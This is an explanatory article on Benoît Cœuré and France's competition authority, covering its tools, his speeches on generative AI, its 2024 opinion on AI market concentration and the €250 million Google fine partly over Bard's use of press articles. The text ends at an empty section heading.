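# Benoît Cœuré and French competition enforcement in generative AI

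## Who is Benoît Cœuré, what can his authority do, and what does he say about AI?

Benoît Cœuré is a French economist and civil servant who has been president of the Autorité de la concurrence (the authority), France's independent competition regulator, since January 2022. Competition regulators pursue cartels, act against companies that abuse their market power, and review mergers. Under Cœuré, the authority has applied competition law to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, and to the large technology companies that supply much of what those systems need.

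Cœuré came to the job from finance. His official career summary, on the website of the Autorité de la concurrence, starts in 1992 at INSEE, the national statistics institute, and continues from 1995 at the French Treasury and Agence France Trésor, which manages the state's debt. He was deputy director general of the Treasury from 2009 to 2011 and sat on the Executive Board of the European Central Bank from 2012 to 2019. In 2020 and 2021 he headed the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that serves central banks. Before turning to antitrust, he had also followed the tech giants' move into financial services during his six years as chair of a BIS committee on payments, according to Global Competition Review. Since the start of 2025 he has also chaired the Competition Committee of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries.

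Emmanuel Macron intends to keep Cœuré in the post, on the prime minister's proposal, according to the Élysée's notice of 4 December, *Proposition de renouvellement de Benoît Cœuré à la présidence* (2026). Under Article 13 of the Constitution, the relevant committee in each house of parliament must first vote on the nomination. The committees can block it only if at least three fifths of their combined votes are against it. Neither had voted by 5 December.

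### The authority's tools

The authority's mildest tool is the opinion, a published market analysis with recommendations. It is not binding and does not find any company guilty. The authority can write one at the government's request or on its own initiative, about a draft law or any competition question that deserves public debate. A recent example is Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) on AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps for a user with some autonomy.

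A decision, by contrast, is a binding ruling on named companies. Some decisions concern cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices or share out customers. Others concern abuse of dominance, in which a company with great market power unlawfully excludes rivals or exploits customers or suppliers. Dominance itself is legal. In one abuse case, the authority fined several companies of one local group €2.1 million in October 2026 for abusing their dominant position in cargo handling at a port in Mayotte, a French territory in the Indian Ocean (Autorité de la concurrence, *Port de Longoni à Mayotte*, 2026).

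Fines on the largest companies run much higher. Cœuré (2025), in *34th Annual International Bar Association Communications and Competition Law Conference*, recalled that Google had to pay €220 million in 2021 for favouring its own online advertising technology. A company can also close a case by offering commitments, which become binding once the authority accepts them. In the same speech, he gave the example of Meta, the owner of Facebook, which offered commitments in June 2022 to settle concerns about its behaviour in online advertising. They were the first Meta had ever offered to an antitrust authority, and it chose to apply them outside France too, although the authority has no jurisdiction there.

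Because full cases take years, the authority can issue interim measures, which are temporary orders that hold until it decides the case. Since a 2021 reform, it can do so without a complainant's request, and it can reject complaints that don't match its priorities.

Merger control is the review of deals that give one company control of another. It normally applies to deals above set size thresholds, before they take effect. The authority can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or block it. The level of the thresholds affects how many deals need review. On 30 November 2026, for example, the Autorité de la concurrence announced in *Un plus grand nombre d'opérations de concentration dans le commerce de détail* (2026) that more retail deals in France's overseas territories would need its approval in advance.

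### Who investigates and who decides

Cœuré cannot investigate a company and fine it by himself. The authority, which employs nearly 200 people, separates investigation from judgement. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Organisation chart* shows that the investigation teams answer to the General Rapporteur, while the administrative staff, the legal service and the communication department report to Cœuré as president. Under *Article L461-4 of the French Commercial code*, the economy minister, rather than Cœuré, appoints the General Rapporteur after consulting the authority's Board. The General Rapporteur then appoints the deputies and the case officers. The Autorité de la concurrence (2025) announced the appointment of the current General Rapporteur, Umberto Berkani, in April 2025.

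After the investigators finish and the company has had a chance to reply, the case goes to the Board, which Cœuré chairs. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Missions* page, its 17 members come from the senior courts or were chosen for their economic expertise. Its panels decide by majority, and the chair of a panel breaks a tie. A panel therefore decides any fine on a technology company, using a file built by investigators who do not take orders from Cœuré. He has more power to act alone in merger control, where the Commercial Code lets the president, or a vice-president he designates, take certain decisions without a panel, notably those that end the first phase of a review. He also runs the institution's administration, represents it abroad, and argues in public.

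### What belongs to the European Commission

The authority enforces EU law as well as French law. Since 2004, national authorities have applied the EU treaty's bans on anticompetitive agreements (Article 101) and abuse of dominance (Article 102) alongside the European Commission. They divide cases through the European Competition Network so that two authorities do not pursue the same case without good reason.

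Unlike competition law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets advance rules for very large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. A breach of those rules is enough, with no need to prove abuse case by case. The Commission leads its enforcement, and national authorities help. The two regimes can apply to different services of the same company. Autorité de la concurrence's *Le problème à trois corps* (2026), the text of a speech by Cœuré, gives a German example in which the DMA covered certain Google practices in its search engine, a designated service, while the German authority dealt with the same practices in Gmail, which is not designated, under German competition law. A gatekeeper that is also dominant may face both laws for the same conduct.

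### What Cœuré has argued about AI

His speeches do not bind the Board or the investigators, though he often uses them to report what the authority has found. In a June 2023 speech, he still spoke of AI as a matter for the future (Autorité de la concurrence, 2023). He called Europe a regulatory superpower that had already offered the world its model for data protection and would offer one for AI "tomorrow".

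He made a fuller case on 19 March 2024 in Basel, at a BIS meeting on big technology companies in insurance. In *Artificial intelligence*, Cœuré (2024) asked the audience to imagine 2030 in a world where competition policy had failed to keep watch on AI. In that world, a few tech giants dominated AI-based insurance services, and small insurers were stuck with one supplier because its systems would not work with anyone else's. These insurers paid too much for less innovative products and handed over their data and their decisions. The phrase in his title came from a former BIS colleague, Hyun Song Shin: AI should be a public square, open to smaller players, and not a walled garden.

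His reason was how enforcement had gone in the 2010s, and he was fairly hard on his own profession. Enforcers did act against the big platforms, he said, citing the Commission's record fines on Google and French orders in online advertising. But they often acted too late, because they needed time to understand how these markets worked, including network effects, by which a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. Meanwhile, most of the markets tipped towards a single winner. He thought AI was starting from a worse position. The pioneers of the early 2000s were students in basements, whereas generative AI was "already very concentrated around a few incumbents with strong market power", some of which had repeatedly broken competition law.

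He was worried about control of cloud computing, access to data, and the concentration of scarce specialists in a few companies. He was also worried about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and Microsoft's partnership with the French start-up Mistral AI. Competition authorities had not examined the substance of most of these deals. He called his views preliminary because the authority's inquiry was still under way. He wanted regulators to build knowledge first, then intervene early where needed, and to work together across borders and fields. He left open the large question of whether to try competition law first when a new problem appears, as in the past, or to write rules in advance.

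Sixteen days later, in Brussels, he sounded less enthusiastic about the technology itself. Commenting on *The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI*, a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and speaking only for himself, Cœuré (2024) said that AI "raises expectations which are disproportionate to its current economic significance". Acemoglu had estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by 0.7%, and GDP by slightly more than 1%. Cœuré called this reasonable and conservative, and noted that it was at the low end of existing estimates; economists at Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7% gain in global GDP. In Basel he had called generative AI an unprecedented opportunity and quoted a forecast, from a report to the French government, that AI would add €250 billion to €420 billion to France's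 GDP in 2034. The two speeches are slightly in tension, although his remark in Brussels about disproportionate expectations referred only to AI's "current" significance.

He then asked what could make the gains even smaller than Acemoglu's modest estimate. The gains depend on AI companies continuing to innovate and on the rest of the economy adopting what they make, and weak competition could hurt both.

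On the first, he pointed to data, computing power, cloud services, skills and money, which large companies already partly held. Each of these inputs gives larger companies an advantage. Training a leading model costs a great deal before it earns anything (he cited a public estimate of more than $600 million for Google's Gemini), and developers learn more from larger datasets. A company that controls the inputs can shut out rival model developers or extract money from customers, for instance by bundling AI with its other services. He called AI a rare case of a potentially disruptive innovation that incumbents controlled from an early stage.

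He was "(cautiously) more optimistic" about adoption. Running a trained model to produce answers (inference) costs much less than training it. Hospitals, factories and universities can also use their own data to adapt a model to their needs, so the advantage of size should weaken closer to the customer. But if providers lock customers in by making it expensive to switch between AI services or use several at once, companies will adopt AI more slowly and the productivity gains will take longer to spread. He saw no major obstacle of this kind at the time.

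In his Brussels comments, he also made his clearest remarks on dangers beyond prices and market shares. He named the manipulation of elections, the steering of public opinion and the capture of the regulatory process, and said that protecting democracy "should very much be on antitrust enforcers' minds". He presented all three as consequences of market power, so he was extending his competition argument more than offering a separate theory of AI risk. He did not say what an antitrust authority would do about them. He also complained that developers were not open about the data they trained on. He said that material anyone can read online may still belong to someone, and cited the authority's recent €250 million fine on Google, which partly concerned the use of press articles to train its chatbot. He warned that algorithms could increase the risk of tacit collusion, in which competitors keep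 prices high without agreeing to, but said AI might also help authorities detect cartels and make it easier for a company to break ranks with its rivals.

Cœuré opened a conference in Budapest on 22 October 2024, after the authority had published its June opinion on generative AI, so he could draw on its findings. He said in Autorité de la concurrence's *50th European Competition Day* (2024) that a few large companies had privileged access to data, computing capacity and talent, and that their reach across neighbouring markets gave them unmatched access to users. They could therefore use dominance in one area to entrench an advantage in AI. He saw "cause for worry" in barriers to entry so high that few small or young rivals might get in.

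He also rejected the charge that competition rules hold European industry back. Companies have to compete at home before they can succeed abroad, he argued, so in many respects "competition policy is industrial policy". He wanted national authorities to keep using Article 102 against conduct the DMA doesn't cover, while accepting that the Commission steers the DMA. He also said they needed a new legal basis for reviewing harmful digital mergers too small for compulsory notification. The Commission had reviewed such mergers when national authorities referred them, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled that out. France raised its notification thresholds in September 2026, but companies can now face a review after the event, according to Option Finance's introduction to an interview with him.

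Cœuré's Paris speech of 29 April 2025 was about cooperation between countries, above all between Europe and the United States. He mentioned generative AI once, as the subject of a G7 statement, but his argument is still relevant to AI because the companies are largely the same. He said that remedies in digital cases usually apply only in the country that orders them, so several authorities investigate the same conduct and do better if they learn from one another. Both the American and the EU cases against Google's advertising business could build on the French one of 2021. With a trade war developing, he asked governments to keep antitrust and DMA enforcement out of it. He argued that enforcement should not depend on a company's nationality, and that a government that objects to unfair foreign behaviour has other instruments, such as anti-dumping duties and the screening of foreign investments.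 Using antitrust as a weapon, in his view, would destroy trust and harm the businesses and consumers it is meant to protect.

On 28 September 2026, Cœuré spoke about overlapping laws at the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. He said it was no longer possible to apply each law as if it belonged to a separate universe. Competition law had long applied alongside consumer and intellectual property law, and the EU had added rules on personal data, digital markets, digital services, data sharing and AI. One practice may now fall under several of these laws. The authority's cases on related rights (the right of publishers and news agencies to negotiate payment when platforms reuse their content) involve both competition and intellectual property law, and its case on Apple's tracking-consent system involved both competition law and privacy.

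He thought the complexity could even be useful because it offers more targeted remedies, provided that the authorities deal with the friction. For gatekeepers, he wanted national authorities and the Commission to choose the best instrument case by case, according to how fast they must act and which measures would work. That partly answers the question he had left open in Basel. He returned to it on 20 November in Bonn, while closing a Franco-German meeting on competition. He said in Autorité de la concurrence's *10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence* (2026) that advance rules and after-the-fact enforcement had to work together, and that authorities had a duty to understand fast-changing markets so that their interventions stay relevant. Merger control is under pressure to take in aims such as sovereignty and the green transition, but he did not want to raise the expectation that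 his authority could settle trade-offs that belong to elected politicians.

Between 2024 and 2026, he grew more definite about the evidence of concentration and about how to combine the legal instruments. It is harder to tell whether he also changed his mind about the economic weight of AI. His remark of April 2024 was about AI's significance at that moment, and later in the same talk he suspected that generative AI's consequences for the economics of data would "in any case be massive". In September 2026 he spoke of a rapid transformation of the economy, most visible in the digital field, and in Bonn he called the pace of change in digital markets remarkable. Both comments are about digital markets in general, so reading a new estimate of AI into them would be a stretch. He had said in Brussels that one purpose of estimating AI's economic weight was to help "budget the time that policymakers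 should spend on the issue". His own institution now spends a good deal of time on AI. On 4 December 2026, for example, it co-hosted a summit of G7 competition authorities in Paris on the key inputs of AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*, 2026).

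## Why did the authority warn in 2024 that generative AI could end up in few hands?

The authority warned of concentration because building a large AI model takes specialised chips, cloud computing, data, skilled staff and a lot of money, and a handful of technology companies already had better access to all five than anyone else. The full argument is in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector*, which an eight-member panel chaired by Cœuré adopted on 28 June 2024.

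The authority had opened the inquiry on its own initiative in February. About 40 companies and other parties and 10 associations answered its public consultation, and it interviewed suppliers, customers, government departments and foreign regulators. In May the panel heard Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the telecoms operator Orange and France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors.

The authority prepared its opinion quickly for a regulator, and the evidence reflects that. Much of the opinion rests on what companies, usually unnamed, told the authority about their suppliers and rivals, and many of them had something to gain from its conclusions. The authority did not calculate market shares. It thought it premature to define the markets or decide who had power in them, although it wrote that Nvidia, the American chip designer, "appears to have a dominant position" in the components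 for training models. It therefore warned only that the advantages of the large companies "create the conditions for strong concentration".

The opinion deals mainly with how companies build and adapt foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. It covers chatbots and other finished products only briefly.

### What a newcomer needs

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, which requires chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Most developers use Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). One company told the Autorité de la concurrence that training without GPUs would take 1,000 times as long. An H100, Nvidia's standard chip for this work in 2024, cost €30,000 to €40,000, and a foundation model needed several thousand of them. Five thousand would cost at least €150 million, excluding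 electricity.

Even developers with enough money could struggle to get chips, because demand had exceeded supply since 2023. Large buyers could negotiate preferential deals, and Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2024. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were also designing their own chips, but seemed reluctant to sell them outside their own clouds. A newcomer had to wait for Nvidia's chips or rent computing power, often from a company it hoped to compete with.

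Nvidia's software, CUDA, is an obstacle mainly for rival chipmakers. Developers use it to program Nvidia's chips, it doesn't work on other companies' chips, and most common AI tools rely on it. A cheaper chip from Nvidia's rival AMD is of little use to a developer whose code and skills are based on CUDA. France Digitale also feared that chip suppliers might fix prices, restrict supply or treat customers unequally. The authority's investigators had already raided the graphics card sector in September 2023.

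Most developers rent their computing power from cloud providers. Only a few companies, such as Meta and Samsung, have data centres big enough to do without the cloud. The three leading cloud providers in France, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop models. Renting spares a newcomer the upfront cost of hardware, but its supplier can also be a competitor. The cloud providers are also an important sales channel, because business customers find and use models from many developers in their marketplaces.

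To win start-ups early, cloud providers give them cloud credits, which are free or discounted computing for a limited time. Google offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 over two years, $150,000 more than it offered other start-ups. Amazon offered up to $300,000 in additional credits to those that used its own AI chips. The credits help young companies, but the authority worried that by the time they run out, a start-up has built its product around one provider's tools and moving is expensive. Some automated tools produce a model that runs only on the provider's own infrastructure, so a customer who leaves has to build it again. A smaller cloud company with a better service may still lose the customer because it can't afford to give away as much. A French law of May 2024 limits such credits to one year and bans exclusivity conditions.

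Developers train mostly on data that anyone can find online, such as the free web archive Common Crawl, but the Autorité de la concurrence heard that good public data was getting harder to use. Publishers were suing developers or blocking the robots that collect web pages, and Twitter and the discussion site Reddit had raised the price of bulk access in 2023. As free data shrinks, the data a company already owns, such as the roughly 10 billion videos on Google's YouTube, or can buy matters more. Google agreed to pay $60 million a year for data from Reddit, and OpenAI's deal with the newspaper group News Corp was reportedly worth close to $250 million over five years.

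Small developers can't match those sums. A dominant company might even gain by overpaying, because it could recover the money later through the market power it gained when rivals dropped out. The authority thought that this could be an abuse of dominance, and that exclusivity clauses would make it worse. But it also noted that selling data to one developer doesn't use it up, so a publisher can sell it again to a smaller one for less. It knew of no press publisher that had done so. It considered news articles fairly unimportant for training, where they are a small part of a very large dataset, but essential for chatbots that answer questions about recent events.

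Skilled staff are scarce, even though a developer doesn't need many. Mistral AI, founded in April 2023, released its first model within months and still had only 22 employees that December. But the staff must have worked on such models before, because much of the craft comes only with practice, and a small, experienced team is easy for a larger company to hire away. In March 2024 two co-founders of Inflection, an American developer, left to run Microsoft's new AI division, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's 70 staff without buying the company. Nine months earlier, Microsoft had been among the investors that put $1.3 billion into Inflection. The authority said that regulators could examine such a hiring as a merger or as an attempt to exclude a competitor, but that the companies it consulted had no particular concerns about restrictions in the labour market.

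Developers have to pay for all of this again with each new model. Stanford University estimated that OpenAI spent over $4 million on training GPT-3 and over $78 million on GPT-4. Companies in generative AI raised about $4 billion in 2022 and over $22 billion in 2023, even though start-up funding worldwide fell by 38% that year. Despite this growth, the authority concluded that few investors can afford to pay for the computing power, and that several of them are the companies that sell it.

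The authority wrote only a few lines about energy in 2024. It cited Microsoft's agreement to buy power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company, as a possible sign that large companies would secure cheaper energy through private deals, leaving smaller rivals with higher costs. It returned to energy in a separate study in December 2025.

### Why it helps to be present at every stage

A company that only makes models has to recover its training costs from those models. Google and Microsoft, which the Autorité de la concurrence found were active at every stage from chips to finished products, have more ways to recover theirs. Training is largely a fixed cost, so the cost per user falls as the number of users grows, and both companies can offer a new model to people who already use their search engines and office software. They can also adapt one model to many products, as Google did with a medical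 version of Gemini, and use customers' reactions to improve the next model. Profits from cloud computing can pay for their research, while a start-up has to ask its investors for more money.

These advantages are ordinary, and some are good for customers. The legal risk begins when a company uses its hold on one market to win another. It could tie an AI assistant to its office software, giving customers little reason to try a rival's, or favour its own models over its rivals' (self-preferencing). The authority gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Google's AI summaries in search as examples of products that could raise concerns about tying, but did not find either unlawful. It suggested that regulators should sometimes examine a company's whole ecosystem of linked products rather than one market at a time. *Generative artificial intelligence*, the Autorité de la concurrence's online summary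 of the opinion, more bluntly describes the large companies as having "a huge advantage over their competitors".

Running costs may slightly limit the advantage of size in generative AI. Every answer uses computing power, so each extra user adds a significant cost, unlike in many earlier digital services.

### What could lower the barriers

Public supercomputers are one alternative to the cloud. France's Jean Zay is free for researchers who publish their work, and a team from the engineering school CentraleSupélec trained a French-English model on it. But it is small by industry standards. An extension in 2024 was to add 1,456 H100 chips, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 model on clusters of 24,000 chips. Users also get access for only weeks or months, so a start-up can train a model there but can't run a commercial service.

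Better techniques also save money. A "mixture of experts" model is divided into specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each question. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, for example, uses 39 billion of its 141 billion weights at a time. Developers can also train a model on the output of another. Researchers at Stanford adapted a version of Meta's Llama with data from ChatGPT that cost less than $600 to generate. The Autorité de la concurrence doubted that such techniques would soon replace very large models. Google's Gemini Ultra, from late 2023, took nearly seven million times as much computing to train as the company's Transformer model of 2017.

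Many developers publish their models' weights, which lets other companies run and adapt the models. The authority thought these open-weight models helped companies that build products on existing models but were of little use to companies that want to train their own. The developer also sets the licence terms. Meta's licence required a separate agreement for services with more than 700 million users, and one company warned that a developer might release a model openly, then restrict access once customers depended on it.

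### Partnerships: the case of Microsoft and Mistral AI

Start-ups that can't afford all this look for a partner that can, as OpenAI did with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. The Autorité de la concurrence called such deals essential to the sector's development, but saw several ways they could weaken competition. An investor that shares in a start-up's revenue has less reason to compete hard against it, and may adopt the start-up's model instead of developing its own. It may also learn the start-up's plans and prices. The danger grows when one company invests in several rivals, as Microsoft did with OpenAI and Mistral.

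Microsoft's deal with Mistral, announced in February 2024, is a good test of the law because it was small. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), describes the terms. Microsoft put €15 million into bonds that would convert into shares if Mistral raised more money. Mistral agreed to use Microsoft's Azure cloud and to offer its main commercial models there. The companies also left open the possibility of joint research.

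Merger control applies only if a deal gives the investor control, which in French law means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over the company. An investor can have that without voting shares. In 1991 the authority's predecessor concluded that Gillette had decisive influence over the owner of the rival Wilkinson brand through convertible bonds and commercial agreements, though the bonds gave it no votes. So whether Microsoft's bond purchase gave it control depends on the rights that came with the bonds.

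The CMA examined those rights under the UK's "material influence" test, which is easier to meet than the French one. In May 2024 it found that the partnership did not amount to a merger it could review. Microsoft had no board seat or veto, and would own less than 1% of Mistral if the bonds converted. Azure supplied a fairly modest share of Mistral's contracted computing power, and Mistral remained free to offer its models elsewhere, including on Amazon's cloud. A deal that does not meet the UK test would very likely not meet the French one either. French merger control also requires the target's revenue to exceed the thresholds, which would have been a further hurdle for a company barely a year old.

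Other regulators were looking at Microsoft's much larger investment in OpenAI. The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review that deal under EU merger rules. The German authority had examined the deal in 2023 and concluded that Microsoft's influence amounted to a merger but had too little connection with Germany for a review.

In its Towercast ruling of March 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national authority can examine a merger below the notification thresholds after it is completed, as a possible abuse of dominance. In Decision 24-D-05 of 2 May 2024, the French authority held that it could also examine such mergers as anticompetitive agreements. It dismissed the case, in which its investigators had accused three animal-waste processors of dividing up territory by selling parts of their businesses to each other. Both rulings concern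 mergers, so they would probably not help against Microsoft's bonds in Mistral, though they might matter if Microsoft later bought the company outright.

The ordinary rules on agreements and abuse are better suited to a stake without control. The Court of Justice held in 1987 that buying a minority stake in a competitor is not unlawful in itself, but can be if the stake serves to influence the competitor's commercial conduct, for instance because the deal includes commercial cooperation or prepares a later takeover. Microsoft and Mistral both develop models, and their deal included cooperation. An authority would still have to prove that the deal restricted competition, which is hard when Mistral can buy computing power and sell its models elsewhere.

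The Autorité de la concurrence also raised the issue of collective dominance, in which several linked companies follow a common policy and can act largely without regard to competitors and customers. It thought investments by several companies in the same start-up might be examined as possible collective dominance. Nvidia and Microsoft had both bought Mistral's bonds, with Nvidia buying more. But investing in the same start-up doesn't show that two companies act together, and collective dominance is unlawful only if companies abuse it.

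The CMA's evidence makes a good case that so small a stake is harmless on the terms of this deal, but in general the percentage is a poor guide to harm. The CMA accepted that a contract for computing power or distribution could give a cloud company material influence over a developer that came to depend on it. Microsoft had no formal decision-making power at OpenAI either, yet it was involved in the upheaval there in November 2023, when it briefly recruited OpenAI's dismissed founder, Sam Altman, before OpenAI took him back.

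A regulator can therefore learn more from the contracts than from the shareholding, but the French authority complained that it often couldn't see the contracts. In 2014 the Commission proposed that companies report stakes of about 20% in competitors, suppliers or customers, or stakes above 5% with extra rights. It later shelved the plan, which would not have covered Microsoft's holding in Mistral.

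The higher notification thresholds of September 2026 exempt more deals from advance approval. France also extended the authority's power to call in deals on its own initiative, according to *Concurrence vs. souveraineté*, the record of a round table on mergers (Delaunay and Portmann, 2026). At the round table, the legal director of the French financial technology company Qonto was pleased that her company's acquisitions fell below the thresholds because it could complete them fairly quickly.

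Option Finance reported in its introduction to an interview with Cœuré that the authority was also preparing to weigh a merger's possible benefits to the economy alongside its effects on competition. He urged companies to document those benefits thoroughly so that the authority could consider them from the first phase of a review. In Bonn in November, he said that the Commission's new merger guidelines would be an important reference on how far to consider public aims other than competition (Autorité de la concurrence). As a result, AI start-ups may face fewer compulsory filings and more uncertainty about a later review. Changing the size thresholds does not change the definition of control, so a deal like Microsoft's with Mistral would probably still escape merger review.

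### How long the analysis could hold

The market was changing while the authority studied it. The opinion lists 15 main new models from 12 companies, including Mistral and Anthropic, for the period from 8 February to 24 June 2024 alone. That is a lot of developers for a sector at risk of concentration, though several were the large companies themselves and others relied on funding from them. The companies the authority consulted also expected computing power to become easier to access as more chipmakers competed.

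The Autorité de la concurrence wrote that its analysis assumed the technology would continue to be based on large language models, and that a move beyond such models would need a new analysis. A technique that required far fewer chips or far less data, for instance, would remove much of the reason for the warning.

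## Which AI practices has the authority acted against?

The authority has fined one company, Google, over conduct involving generative AI. It imposed the €250 million fine in March 2024, partly because Google had used press articles in its chatbot Bard without telling the publishers. Most of the case was about an older dispute over how much Google should pay for showing news in its search engine. The authority has since intervened in a similar dispute between publishers and Meta that did not involve AI, and its investigation into Nvidia is unfinished.

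### How a dispute over news extracts came to include AI

In July 2019, following an EU directive of that April, France gave publishers and news agencies related rights so that they could negotiate payment from platforms that display their content. That November, the magazine publishers' union SEPM, the newspaper alliance Apig and the news agency Agence France-Presse complained to the authority about how Google was responding to the law. The authority was concerned, among other things, that Google treated all headlines as free to use, whatever their length, and would not negotiate over them.

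The Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024* (2024) is the last of four decisions the authority issued in four years, and it recounts the other three. In April 2020 the authority ordered Google, as an interim measure, to negotiate in good faith. Google challenged the order in the Paris Court of Appeal and lost. In July 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for disobeying the order and threatened it with a further €300,000 for each day of delay. Google appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

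In June 2022, the authority closed the original case by accepting seven commitments from Google in Decision 22-D-13. The commitments became binding that July for five years, and the authority can renew them once. Accuracy, an outside firm, became the monitoring trustee, which checks on the authority's behalf that Google complies.

Google launched Bard, now called Gemini, in France on 13 July 2023. A week later the authority, on its own initiative, opened a review of Google's compliance with its seven commitments. A panel chaired by Cœuré adopted Decision 24-D-03 on 15 March 2024, and the authority announced it on 20 March. The panel found that Google had broken four of the commitments, as well as its promise to cooperate with the trustee.

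| What Google promised | What the authority found |
|---|---|
| Commitment 1: negotiate payment in good faith, on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria | Google's explanations of its offers were opaque, it left out some of the revenue it owed a share of, and it did not disclose Bard's use of press content |
| Commitment 2: give publishers the information they need to judge an offer | The data were late, incomplete or unrelated to the offers |
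| Commitment 4: make an offer that meets the first commitment within three months | The offers did not meet the first commitment |
| Commitment 6: keep the negotiations from affecting other business between Google and the press | Publishers could not refuse Bard without also disappearing from Google Search |
| Cooperate with the trustee | Google withheld information, paid the trustee late and tried to hear of its doubts before the authority did |

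Much of the decision is about how Google calculated its offers to publishers. If a page of search results earned €1 in advertising and showed ten results, Google credited each result with €0.10. If three of them contained press content, €0.30 went into a pool, and Google offered the publishers a percentage of that pool. But news also earns Google money indirectly, because people who come for it go on to make other searches and give Google more data for targeting advertisements. The Paris court had indicated that this indirect revenue was the larger part. Google offered a lump sum for it, to be shared among all publishers, worth less than 1% of its 2022 search advertising revenue in France.

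Google's own figures made that sum look low. Visits that included Google News or Discover, its feed of recommended articles, earned over 50% more on average than other visits. The news may not have caused the extra revenue, since people who read news on Google may simply search more. Google also paid nothing for results that showed only a headline, which made up 20% to 30% of what Google News displayed in September 2022.

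### What the authority found about Bard

Google told the investigators that Bard worked in five stages. Google collected data, trained a foundation model called PaLM 2 on it, and adjusted the model for conversation. When a user asked a question, Bard sent a query to Google Search for up-to-date facts, a step known as grounding. Bard then wrote an answer, and a filter was supposed to remove drafts containing recognisable press content.

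Google acknowledged that some of the training data came from the websites of publishers and news agencies, but did not say whether any of them were French when investigators asked. The Autorité de la concurrence found that Google had used press content for training until at least February 2023, and for grounding and answers after the launch. Google had told neither the publishers nor the authority, even while negotiating the 2022 commitments, when it was already collecting such data. The authority treated this failure to disclose as a breach of the transparency duty in the first commitment.

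The sixth commitment was about publishers' ability to refuse. For example, a regional newspaper might get half its online readers from Google Search and be asking Google for €100,000 a year for the extracts displayed there, but not want Bard to use its articles. Before 28 September 2023, it could refuse only by blocking Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, which would also remove its articles from Search, News and Discover. The newspaper would lose half its readers and, with no extracts on display, would have nothing to charge for, while Google would lose one newspaper among many. The newspaper would therefore not block the crawler, Bard would use its articles for free, and the newspaper could not credibly threaten to withhold them in the negotiations.

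On 28 September 2023, Google introduced Google-Extended, an instruction that website owners can add to the file that tells crawlers what they may collect. According to Google, it keeps a site's content out of training and grounding without affecting the site's place in search results. It works only for the future, and Google said it could not remove a site from a model it had already trained because the model contained no copy of the data.

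The investigators tested the new opt-out tool on 10 October. The French broadcaster TF1 had opted out on two of its sites, yet Bard still gave a detailed summary of TF1's news and cited those sites as its sources. The test covered only one broadcaster, but the authority relied on it to call the opt-out "still unsatisfactory" at the time of the investigators' report three days later. The authority disagreed with the trustee, who had just judged Google's compliance with the sixth commitment satisfactory but whose view does not bind the authority.

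### What the €250 million was for

The €250 million fine was a single sum for all of Google's breaches, most of which were about payment for search results, and the authority did not say how much of it was for Bard. It objected that Google had not disclosed that it trained Bard on press articles, and that publishers could not refuse this use without also disappearing from Search. It did not find that training on press articles was unlawful in itself.

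The fine came out of a settlement procedure, in which a company agrees not to contest the breaches, the General Rapporteur proposes a minimum and a maximum fine, and the panel chooses a figure between them. Google settled in December 2023 without admitting guilt. In a blog post on the day the authority announced the fine, Google said it had settled because it was time to move on, and called the amount disproportionate. The fine was less than 1% of the legal maximum of €26.86 billion, which was a tenth of the worldwide turnover of Google's parent company.

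Google also offered corrective measures, mostly about payment. It would drop a rule that had denied payment to publications owed less than €100, and would value indirect revenue at no less than its direct revenue from Search. On AI, it promised only to give publishers a written summary of how Bard, and later Gemini, used their content in France, and to tell them about the tools for controlling that use. It did not offer to pay for AI uses.

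The Autorité de la concurrence did not decide whether related rights cover an AI service's use of press articles, a question that *Related rights* (2024), its press release on the fine, describes as unsettled. If related rights do cover this use, publishers can demand payment under the 2019 law. Otherwise, publishers would have to rely on other rights or on private deals, such as those some newspaper groups have made with OpenAI.

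### Does copyright belong in a competition case?

MediaLaws' *Google vs. Publishers*, a legal commentary, places the decision on the border between antitrust and copyright. One could object that the authority crossed that border, because whether an AI developer must pay for an article depends on what publishers own, which legislators and copyright courts normally decide. A competition authority that closely supervises negotiations over these rights could influence their scope and price. Companies also need to know what they have promised, and Google made its commitments before Bard existed. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Google and the French Neighbouring Rights Saga* (2024) welcomed the authority's flexibility in applying an earlier commitment to a new development, but called it a source of uncertainty for large platforms.

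The authority answers that the case was about market power from the start. Parliament gave publishers a right to negotiate, and a search engine that publishers can't do without can make that right worthless. Google had proposed the commitments itself to settle concerns about abuse of dominance, and the authority interprets commitments according to their purpose. The Paris Court of Appeal had already accepted in 2020 that Google's blanket refusal to negotiate over headlines might be an abuse. The authority also said that its finding on transparency did not prejudge whether Bard used content protected by copyright.

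This answer is convincing on the opt-out, because a dominant company that makes customers or suppliers give up one service to refuse another raises an ordinary competition problem, whoever owns the articles. It is less convincing on transparency. The first commitment concerned payment for protected content, and unless a publisher asked otherwise, the negotiations left out Google products that did not exist when it applied. If Bard's use of articles might fall outside related rights, it is not obvious why a promise to negotiate transparently obliged Google to disclose that use. The authority could reply that publishers can't bargain over a use they don't know about. Because Google settled, it never argued the point before the panel.

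### Press content since 2024

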